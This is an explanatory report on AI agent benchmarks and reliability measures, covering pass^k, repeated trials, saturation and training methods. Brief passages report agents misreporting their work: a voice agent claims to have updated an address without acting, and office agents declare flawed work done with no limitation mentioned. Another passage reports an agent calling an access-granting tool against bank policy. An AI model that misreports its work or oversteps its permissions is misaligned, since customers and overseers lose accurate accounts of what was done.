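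Sierra reports that the best voice agent score has since risen, from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 took the lead. However, BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for the same model, also on 278 tasks. The two tests may have used different audio conditions or settings. Both scores are well below the 85% that Sierra reports for the leading text models.

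In one of the failed calls, the agent told the customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without making any tool call. The customer would have had no reason to call back until the parcel went to the wrong address.

### Reporting what went wrong

An agent that can't fix a problem can still limit the harm by stopping and reporting it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes that agents should quit when they lack confidence, and tests this behaviour in 12 models. But an agent can only quit over a problem it has noticed, and a recent study of office work suggests that even very capable agents miss most of the errors left in their work.

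Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent sees only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes, so it cannot read the files' text directly. When it finishes, a program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

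The best agents no longer had trouble operating the software. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. Two tasks that require following a drawn line accounted for all of Opus's lost points and more than 80% of Terra's.

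A misread value is hard to notice afterwards. Suppose an agent reads 85 as 65 and types 65 into a report. The next screenshot shows 65, as the agent intended, so checking what it typed will not reveal the mistake. The agent would have to reread the original figure, and might misread it again.

Agents were instructed to finish once they judged the work complete. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Shepard and Salimans found a similar pattern on AutomationBench. The 87% isn't the chance that a given report of success is false, because it leaves out attempts that earned full marks.

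Artificial Analysis also found that retries didn't help much. For the four models in this comparison, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time, which can happen when an agent misreads the same line in the same way on each attempt. If an agent instead got an item wrong by chance one time in ten, three attempts would all fail only once in a thousand.

The other 46% to 71% of losses were on items that the model got right at least once, so a retry could in principle recover many of them. But if an agent reports success after both correct and incorrect attempts, its reports can't be used to decide when to retry or which attempt to keep, so a person or a separate program would have to check the files.

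Switching methods worked better than repeating the same one. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code and viewing images, the top models scored two to three points higher, regaining nearly all the points they had lost. The cost per attempt also fell, from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus.

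## Succeeding every time on the same task

Retrying a task helps only if the agent doesn't fail it every time. Two agents can both score 67% on a single attempt, even though one fails the same third of its tasks every time and the other fails a different third each time. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail. To tell such agents apart, researchers run every task several times and report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

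### Two ways to score repeated attempts

pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)ᵏ, but it runs high on average, because a lucky c raises the power by more than an equally unlucky c lowers it. Yao and colleagues avoid this bias by counting groups of attempts:

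pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, there are 28 pairs of attempts. Of these, 15 have two successes, 12 have one success and one failure, and 1 has two failures. The task's pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or 54%, and its pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The simpler formula would give a pass^2 of 56%.

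pass@k comes from research on code generation. If a model writes five versions of a program and the project's tests pick out the one that works, the four failures cost only time and money. So pass@k shows how often an agent can find a solution when something reliable is there to recognise it. A customer-service agent gets one attempt per customer, and a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong order. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this kind of work, where the question is whether every customer with the same request would get the right result.

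### Why pass^k isn't the average raised to a power

On a benchmark with two tasks, an agent that always completes the first and never the second has the same 50% average success rate as an agent that completes each task half the time. But pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, averaged over tasks, is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives the correct pass^8 only for the second agent, because it finds both tasks equally hard.

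In general, if θ is the agent's chance of success on a task and E means the average over tasks, then pass^k is E[θᵏ], which is never smaller than (E[θ])ᵏ. For two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of the success rates:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

For a given average, then, pass^k is higher when an agent's successes are concentrated on certain tasks.

In 2024, gpt-4o succeeded in 61.2% of retail attempts on τ-bench, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. The drop was evidence of inconsistency, as Yao and colleagues concluded, but gpt-4o could still do some of the tasks fairly dependably. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

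### Twenty attempts at every task

Li and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and four universities, ran each of Thinkingbox's 507 business tasks 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and passed 241 tasks (47.5%) all 20 times. If the tasks had all been equally hard, it would have been expected to pass only about 0.03% of them every time (0.665²⁰), which probably means none.

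Opus 5 never passed another 106 tasks. That leaves 160 with mixed results, on which it succeeded about 60% of the time. The average of 66.5% therefore describes only a minority of the tasks. On the rest, Opus 5 either always passed or always failed, so a few attempts were enough to predict the next result.

The other models divide up the same tasks very differently:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 times | Mixed results |
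|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 81.9% |

The fourth column is the share of tasks with 20 successes, which equals the unbiased estimate when n and k are both 20. Li and colleagues publish higher pass^20 figures for most models, including 17.6% for Kimi-K3 and 10.9% for Qwen3.8-27B, because they use the simpler formula, under which a task with 19 successes out of 20 still counts as 36% of a pass. They chose it because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it barely separates models on hard tasks. But the 47.5% they give for Opus 5 matches its share of tasks with 20 successes, so comparing the published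 figures understates its lead over Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed some attempts and failed others on a quarter of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on four fifths. The tasks were the same, so the spread of difficulty can't depend on the tasks alone. Astra failed 147 tasks on every attempt and Kimi-K3 failed only 31 on every attempt, so at least 116 of the tasks that Astra always failed were possible, because Kimi-K3 passed them at least once. Each task has only one accepted final state, so Astra may have failed some tasks by settling on a reading of the rules that the task's author didn't intend. The reasoning setting may also have contributed, because the models accessed through Azure, including Astra, generally ran at medium effort.

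If a company could run each job 20 times on copies of its records and reliably identify a correct result, Kimi-K3 could complete up to 94% of these tasks, more than any other model tested. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a company's own hardware, could complete 89%. Without a reliable way to check results, Astra is a safer choice than Kimi-K3. It succeeds every time on more than three times as many tasks, and users can more easily learn which tasks it fails and avoid them.

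Passing all 20 attempts at a task doesn't show that an agent will always succeed. An agent with an 86% chance of success on each attempt would pass 20 in a row about one time in twenty. Twenty attempts are enough to distinguish tasks an agent completes dependably from those it completes erratically, but too few to establish the reliability it might need to work unsupervised.

### How Thinkingbox checks for side effects

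An erratic grader could make a steady agent look inconsistent. Thinkingbox largely avoids this by using a program to compare hashes (short codes derived from the data) of the correct database and the database at the end of the conversation. If the hashes differ, the program lists the differences field by field, including extra changes such as a duplicate support ticket.

Of 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models, 43% left at least one unintended change, 25% lacked a required change and 78% left a wrong value somewhere (many attempts had more than one fault). In 81% of the failures, the agent made at least one call of a type that changes data and then ended normally. A grader that checked only for those two things would have passed these attempts.

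In one failed attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to make changes. The bank's policy is to treat this as a new access request. The agent instead called the tool that grants access, which returned an error because the employee already had access. Li and colleagues classify this as a tool error from which the agent didn't recover. By their count, about 80% of failures involve an unrecovered error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. The share is this high partly because they assign attempts with several problems to this category first.

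The database comparison always gives the same result for the same records, so most of the variation between attempts comes from the agent and from the simulated user, whose wording changes each time. Technical problems also contribute. Li and colleagues count a failed request to the model's provider as a failed attempt, so a single failed request rules out a score of 20 out of 20.

### Everyday requests and missing information

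Personal errands are less structured than business workflows, which have fixed rules and records. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 such errands. The OpenClaw Foundation, which maintains one of the harnesses in the test, led the work. The researchers grouped about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants by similarity, and developers turned the common patterns into tasks. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, including emails, receipts and calendars. Some sets of files contain outdated records or phishing messages.

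Ninety of the tasks use rubrics of five to thirteen criteria. A language model judges the result, and an agent must meet every criterion to pass. The first release, in November 2026, covered 12 models. The December revision covers 19 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each task for every combination of model, harness and effort setting, or 84,600 in all.

Averaged over the three effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 66.4% at its highest setting.

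GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of sets of three attempts under identical conditions (pass@3) and passed all three times in 48.8% (pass^3). Across all models, the figures were 59.9% and 26.5%. Both of Astra's figures describe the same attempts, although *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported them as a 75% score that dropped to 49% when the test was repeated. If the tasks had been equally hard for Astra, the figures would have been 95% and 24%, so its failures on everyday tasks are also concentrated in some of them. Still, its results were mixed in about 26% of sets after only three tries, compared with 25% of Thinkingbox tasks after 20.

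Some of that variation may come from the judge, as Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's decisions on single criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them, confirming 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. If an agent did a task correctly every time and the judge wrongly failed one attempt in ten, the agent's pass^3 would be 73% rather than 100%. ShellBench's figures therefore probably somewhat understate agents' consistency.

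A more important complication is what counts as a failure. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and must name the files that settled the questions of budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. This is a real omission, since the user asked for the sources and the choice is harder to check without them, but the user would still have had a good place to eat. Seventy-seven of the 100 tasks have a criterion of this kind. An agent that always makes the right choice but only sometimes names its sources will pass some attempts and fail others, so ShellBench's pass^3 partly measures how complete the agents' answers are.

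Other omissions could matter more. In a task that involves a school pickup, 646 of 846 attempts failed a criterion requiring the plan to account for the pickup. An answer could fail this criterion just by not mentioning it.

Rubio-Licht reports that omitted information caused 51% of failures, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. Koc similarly concludes that finding information and including it in the final answer are separate abilities. The December paper is more cautious about the restaurant task, noting that its counts can't show which records an agent had read or why it left one out.

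Cost affects how often a company can retry a task. Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so five attempts with Sol cost less than one with Astra. But checking five results for errors such as a missing source or a forgotten pickup may take about as long as doing the task.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, borrowed a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all:

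| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Same outcome; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal conditions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
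| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of attempts without a violation; severity of the violations |

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, which would score 0.04.

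To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether its confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reported 70% confidence on every task and succeeded 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would be useless for deciding which results to check. The Brier score combines both qualities and is calculated as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

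Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous mistake.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted the GAIA and τ-bench tasks five times. The researchers also had a model write five rewordings of each task. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, which removes one source of variation and may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

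Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one attempt to the next, but the order varied more.

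### Is the slow progress built into the measures?

Part of it is. Outcome consistency gives full marks for constant failure, so an agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five drops from 1 to 0.36. Its pass^k on the same task has gone up. On Princeton's results page from March 2026, an agent that succeeded in 32.1% of τ-bench attempts scored 0.69 for outcome consistency, while one that succeeded in 78.5% scored 0.50. (Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated this calculation, so the page may not match the final paper exactly.)

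An even starker case comes from Thinkingbox, where GPT-6 Astra and Mistral-Large-3 each had the same result in all 20 attempts on 378 of the 507 tasks. Astra passed 231 of its 378 every time, while Mistral-Large-3 failed all of its 378 every time.

Robustness had little room to rise, because its measures can't exceed 1 and most agents already scored above 0.9. Predictability, by contrast, can rise just because accuracy does. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its success rate, and on the results page the Brier score and success rate are within eleven points for all thirteen agents. If predictability rose in step with accuracy while the other two scores stayed level, overall reliability would rise one third as fast as accuracy.

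The page shows something close to that. The most accurate agent beats the least accurate by 51 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.19 in overall reliability, and predictability accounts for more than four fifths of the reliability gap. The formula would tend to produce a flatter line for reliability than for accuracy in any case, so a flatter line is weak evidence that reliability has been neglected.

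The individual measures are more convincing. Discrimination stagnated on GAIA, although nothing in its definition keeps it from improving. An agent with 78.5% accuracy had an outcome consistency of only 0.50, and the scoring does not explain why it was so low. At that accuracy, consistency could be anywhere from about 0.32, if all tasks were equally hard, to nearly 1.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that accuracy doesn't make reliability redundant, because two models with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 clearly do on Thinkingbox. They accept that a model that never fails would be reliable anyway, but point out that current models are far from that.

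The Princeton study includes no models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it can't show whether the lag continues in newer models. Results on Thinkingbox suggest that it doesn't. GPT-5.2 passed 44 tasks all 20 times, GPT-5.4 passed 128, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 82 and GPT-6 Astra passed 231. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the number of tasks passed every time nearly tripled, even though average success fell by almost four points. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, compared with 102 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although its average success was only seven points higher.

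Reliability rose much faster than accuracy in these comparisons, but they come from one benchmark and cover only repeated success, not rewordings or stated confidence. Astra also failed more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 147 tasks it never passed compared with Sol's 67. On ShellBench, where the requests are looser and the grading is noisier, Astra passed all three attempts in only 65% of the sets in which it passed at least once.

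## How fast scores have risen and why

In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on τ²-bench's new telecom tasks, succeeding in 49% of attempts. By February 2026, about eight months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was available, and it reached 99.3%, according to the LLM Stats page *Tau2 Telecom*.

Scores on the original τ-bench rose more slowly. On the retail tasks, gpt-4o led with 61.2% in June 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 72.2% in 2025 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *TAU-bench Retail* page. A later version of gpt-4o scored 62.6% on that page, so test conditions were probably similar. On the airline tasks, the best score rose from 35.2% to 56%, but newer models then failed to beat it, and GPT-5 scored only 48%. Known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks probably lowered scores. On the other 26, the best agent on Princeton's page *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* succeeded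 in 83.1% of attempts.

OSWorld's desktop tasks, which typically take a person about two minutes, are also close to solved. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). In August 2026, the Chinese company Shizai topped the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%, according to 赵's *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (2026).

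Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the much longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0, though it scored 54.8% with credit for partly finished work. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the model of the same name. This figure probably includes partial credit, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in the same comparison, while its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had completed only about 13% of the workflows. If so, the best score rose by about 18 points from 54.8%, rather than by 52 points from 20.6%.

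The table adds results for τ-Banking and for Terminal-Bench, in which agents do technical work through a command line.

| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Model and harness | Source | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | June 2024 | 61.2% | gpt-4o, basic tool calling | Yao and colleagues | – |
| τ-bench retail | 2025 | 72.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, harness not stated | *TAU-bench Retail* | Roughly |
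| τ-bench airline | June 2024 | 35.2% | gpt-4o, basic tool calling | Yao and colleagues | No, different domain |
| τ-bench airline | 2025 | 56.0% | o4-mini (high effort), tool calling; Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *TAU-bench Airline* | Roughly |
| τ-bench airline, 26 tasks | 2026 | 83.1% | Not stated | *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* | No, faulty tasks removed |
| τ²-bench telecom | June 2025 | 49% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool calling | Barres and colleagues | No, different benchmark |
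| τ²-bench telecom | Early 2026 | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, harness not stated | LLM Stats | Roughly |
| τ-Banking | March 2026 | 25.5% | GPT-5.2, search by terminal | Shi and colleagues | No, different benchmark |
| τ-Banking | Late 2026 | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max, the tester's own setup | Artificial Analysis | Roughly, different tester |
| OSWorld-Verified | June 2026 | 83.5% | Claude Opus 4.8, harness not stated | *OSWorld 2.0* | No, different benchmark |
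| OSWorld | August 2026 | 90.2% | Shizai Agent, a harness whose model is not stated | 赵 | Uncertain |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8, up to 500 steps | *OSWorld 2.0* | No, much longer tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0 | September 2026 | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | OpenAI | No, probably partial credit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | September 2026 | 59.1% | GPT-6 Astra, the tester's own setup | Artificial Analysis | No, different benchmark |

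### The life of a benchmark

Scores on new benchmarks tend to start low, partly because designers choose tasks that current models fail, as Yang and colleagues did for MultiVerse. Developers then use the benchmark to compare versions of their models and may build training tasks that resemble it. Scores can then rise quickly. On AutomationBench, the highest share of workflows completed in full rose from 9.9% in April 2026 to 56.3% in late November.

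As the best scores approach 100%, a benchmark stops separating the leading models, which is called saturation. On τ²-bench telecom, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3% and GPT-5.4 scores 98.9%, a difference of less than half a task out of 114. Any remaining failures may also come from faults in the tasks.

Designers usually respond with harder tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 had 89 tasks, and version 4.0 replaced them with 66 harder ones. Version 4.1 kept those 66 but updated the programs that grade them. In coding, FrontierCode, unlike SWE-bench, also assesses whether the project's maintainers would accept the change.

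Another option is to keep short tasks but grade the steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) has more than 300 tasks with over 2,800 subgoals, which language models check one by one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score leaves developers only a little more room to improve, but checking subgoals also shows whether an agent failed because it clicked in the wrong place or because it pursued an irrelevant goal.

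The browser-based office test by Artificial Analysis was saturated before its release. The designers reworked tasks until a model failed, closed off shortcuts and enlarged the parts that had caused failures, but none of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. The ranking of the best four depended on the two line-following tasks, since all four scored between 99.5% and 100% on the other 50. Artificial Analysis published its findings instead of launching the benchmark.

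Replacing a benchmark's tests can also change how models rank. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 3 September, Astra scored 61 on the firm's index of model ability, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Later that month, after the firm had changed some of the index's tests, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 and Sol scored 47. The scores fell because the index became harder, so a chart that joined the two versions would show a misleading 13-point drop for Fable 5.1.

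### Why τ-Banking left the index

The tests that Artificial Analysis removed from its index in September included τ-Banking, even though the best models still failed about half of its tasks. The firm said its recent changes to the index were meant to bring it closer to real work, include more private tests and reduce saturation. The first two aims fit the removal of τ-Banking better than the third. τ-Banking covers customer support at one company, while its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, spans six departments. τ-Banking's tasks are also public, unlike those of its replacement, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

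The change raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% of the index. Their share is 60% in the later version 5.0, based on the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

τ-Banking was also becoming less useful for ranking the best models, although Artificial Analysis didn't give this as a reason. The top three scores are 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%. The benchmark has only 97 tasks, so the whole range is worth less than one task. A different selection of 97 similar tasks could easily move each score by several points. A small benchmark can therefore stop separating the leaders long before they reach 100%.

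τ-Banking required an agent to question a customer and respond to what the customer said, but its replacement, AutomationBench-AA, doesn't let the agent ask anyone questions. τ-bench was designed in 2024 to measure how well agents handle conversations with customers. None of the nine tests in version 5.0 appears to include one, so a model could now improve its overall rank while getting worse at customer service.

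### New tests with low scores

Models still score low on the newest benchmarks. *GDPx*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and was built with 14 companies that specialise in those fields. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Opus 5.5 is one of the three models that scored 98% on the office tasks.

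The 12% score rules out reading the 98% as evidence that agents have mastered professional work in general. It doesn't measure the share of work in these fields that agents can do, because a benchmark's designers decide how many easy tasks to include, and GDPx tasks aren't a random sample of what practitioners do.

OSWorld 2.0 gives more detail about what still goes wrong. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours and have an average of about 27 checks each. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a PDF tutorial. It must read the amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and respond to a new message that changes the claim partway through. It must also notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

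Opus 4.8 still earned about 43% of the credit, on average, on the workflows it failed. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents failed mainly because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user and skipped final checks. Clicking and coding were smaller problems. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

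Harder tests don't always have longer tasks. In *ITBench-AA*, which uses material from IBM, an agent has to find the cause of a computer system failure from records of it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in mid-2026, 47%, according to Artificial Analysis. The number of turns per task varied almost threefold between models, but longer attempts were not more accurate.

### Longer reasoning

Developers rarely publish enough about a new model to show where its gains came from. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing and keep the rest fixed.

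One such change is that models now reason more before they act. The "think" tool didn't help gpt-4o on τ-bench in 2024, but developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on τ-bench with and without such reasoning. On airline tasks, its success rate was 43.0% with reasoning and 17.6% without. On retail tasks, the rates were almost the same, at 34.1% with reasoning and 35.0% without.

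The difference between the domains makes sense because extra reasoning should help most on tasks that have something to work out, and the airline tasks depend much more on combining arbitrary rules.

More reasoning effort doesn't help every agent. On *TAU-bench Airline*, raising o4-mini's effort from low to high increased its score from 36% to 56%, apparently in the same harness, but in another harness its score was 22% at low effort and 18% at high effort. The two best results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 56% at its ordinary setting and 52% at high effort. Each score comes from one run of 50 tasks, so a four-point difference is not meaningful, and even o4-mini's 20-point gain could be partly luck.

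### Training in simulated tool environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. To train an agent this way, developers need tasks, working tools and an automatic grader, all of which a benchmark like τ-bench supplies.

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in full. The team, from the Chinese company Meituan and two research institutions, started with three sizes of the open model Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

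In the first stage, the researchers trained Qwen3 to imitate example conversations. They generated about 2,000 of these across nine settings. In five settings, a language model simulated the tools' responses, and in the other four, real MCP servers ran the calls. Human experts and another model removed invalid examples before training. Qwen3 learned the basic pattern of calling a tool, reading the result and replying to the customer.

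In the second stage, the model practised on τ-bench's own 115 retail and 50 airline tasks:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times. GPT-4o plays the customer, and the tool calls change a real database.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. The agent earns nothing for partial progress or for well-formed calls.
3. The training algorithm compares the eight attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

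Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

4. The algorithm makes the agent's choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and its choices in the others less likely. It limits the size of each change and ignores the customer's words and the tools' responses, since the agent didn't write them.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, which gives the rare successes a strong influence. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so this kind of training works on tasks that the agent completes only sometimes. As training continued, the share of tasks with eight successes rose and the share with eight failures fell.

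The researchers also made the reward more lenient than τ-bench's. They dropped the requirement that the agent tell the customer particular facts, because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent that returned Mei Davis's water bottle without telling her either sum would have earned full reward in training.

The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were large:

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After both stages | Total gain in points |
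|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% | 25.0 |
| τ-bench airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% | 28.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 17.1 |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% | 21.9 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% | 3.5 |
| Berkeley leaderboard, multi-turn | 19.6% | 26.0% | 28.4% | 8.8 |
| ACEBench, agent tasks | 72.5% | 76.6% | 82.5% | 10.0 |

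The agents seem to have made these gains by exchanging more messages and tool calls, as the number of turns per task rose early in training and then levelled off at 21 to 23. Longer reasoning can't explain the gains, because the researchers kept reasoning mode off and the models' replies didn't get longer.

### Does the skill transfer?

The first two rows of the table measure performance on the tasks used for training, so they show only that the model improved at those tasks. The τ²-bench retail and airline domains have revised tools and rules but cover the same shop and airline. Telecom is a new domain, and the gain there is smaller, at 3.5 points. After training, the model scored higher than GPT-4.1 on τ-bench retail (72.6% to 66.5%) but lower in telecom (28.3% to 38.9%), so the retail results alone would not have shown which model was better at telecom.

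On the telecom tasks, the share of success criteria that the model met rose from 23.7% to 45.1%, so it got further on tasks it still didn't finish. Imitation had lowered the telecom scores of all three model sizes, and reinforcement learning then raised them above their starting points. Reinforcement learning seems to have carried over to the new domain better than imitation did. On the Berkeley leaderboard, however, when Zhao and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, reinforcement learning alone left the score essentially unchanged, at 19.3%.

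*CAST* offers another test, in which Saeidi and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on retail tasks only. A larger model first attempted each of 500 training tasks five times, and other models labelled every action as valid or faulty and gave a reason. A critic model learned to produce these labels. The larger model then attempted the tasks again while the critic checked each action, and the researchers trained the small models to imitate the successful attempts.

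| Domain | 4-billion model, before → after | 8-billion model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Retail (used in training) | 7.2% → 26.1% | 14.1% → 30.0% |
| Airline | 32.5% → 19.0% | 13.5% → 9.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% → 26.4% | 31.9% → 30.6% |
| Telehealth | 22.5% → 33.8% | 32.5% → 37.5% |

Both models improved greatly in retail, but three of the six scores in other domains fell. The telecom and telehealth tests have only 18 and 20 tasks, so the 11-point gain in telehealth amounts to about two tasks. The smaller model's drop in airline may exaggerate how much it got worse. Before training, it scored only 7.2% in retail, and it may have passed airline's refusal tasks by doing very little. Training that made it more likely to act would then have lowered its score on those tasks.

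The critic transferred better than the agents did. When it checked the larger agent's actions during the test, the airline score rose to 20.5% and the telecom score to 38.9%, both higher than before training. Spotting a faulty action may depend less on the details of a domain than knowing what to do next does.

These models are small, and the leading developers train on far more varied tasks. Still, the leading models show a similar pattern, with near-perfect results in technical support that did not carry over to banking support. Within weeks of Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 99.3% in telecom, the best score on τ-Banking was 25.5%. Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best score was only about 40%.

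But scores have also risen quickly on tests that developers can't train on directly. Zapier's leaderboard score rose more than fivefold in eight months, although developers could have trained their models on similar business software. The rise on τ-Banking may be less informative because its tasks are public. The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which agents improve a lot on work that resembles their training and less on other work.

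Developers are also training agents on a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning the workflows of Ironclad, a contract-management firm, into tasks for both training and evaluation. Ironclad's customers may not care whether the resulting skill is general, provided it covers their contracts, but a company whose software is unlike anything in the training has much less reason to trust the same scores.

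### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules an agent must work out by acting, is the clearest example of how much a harness can contribute. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness used for every developer's models and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

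| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
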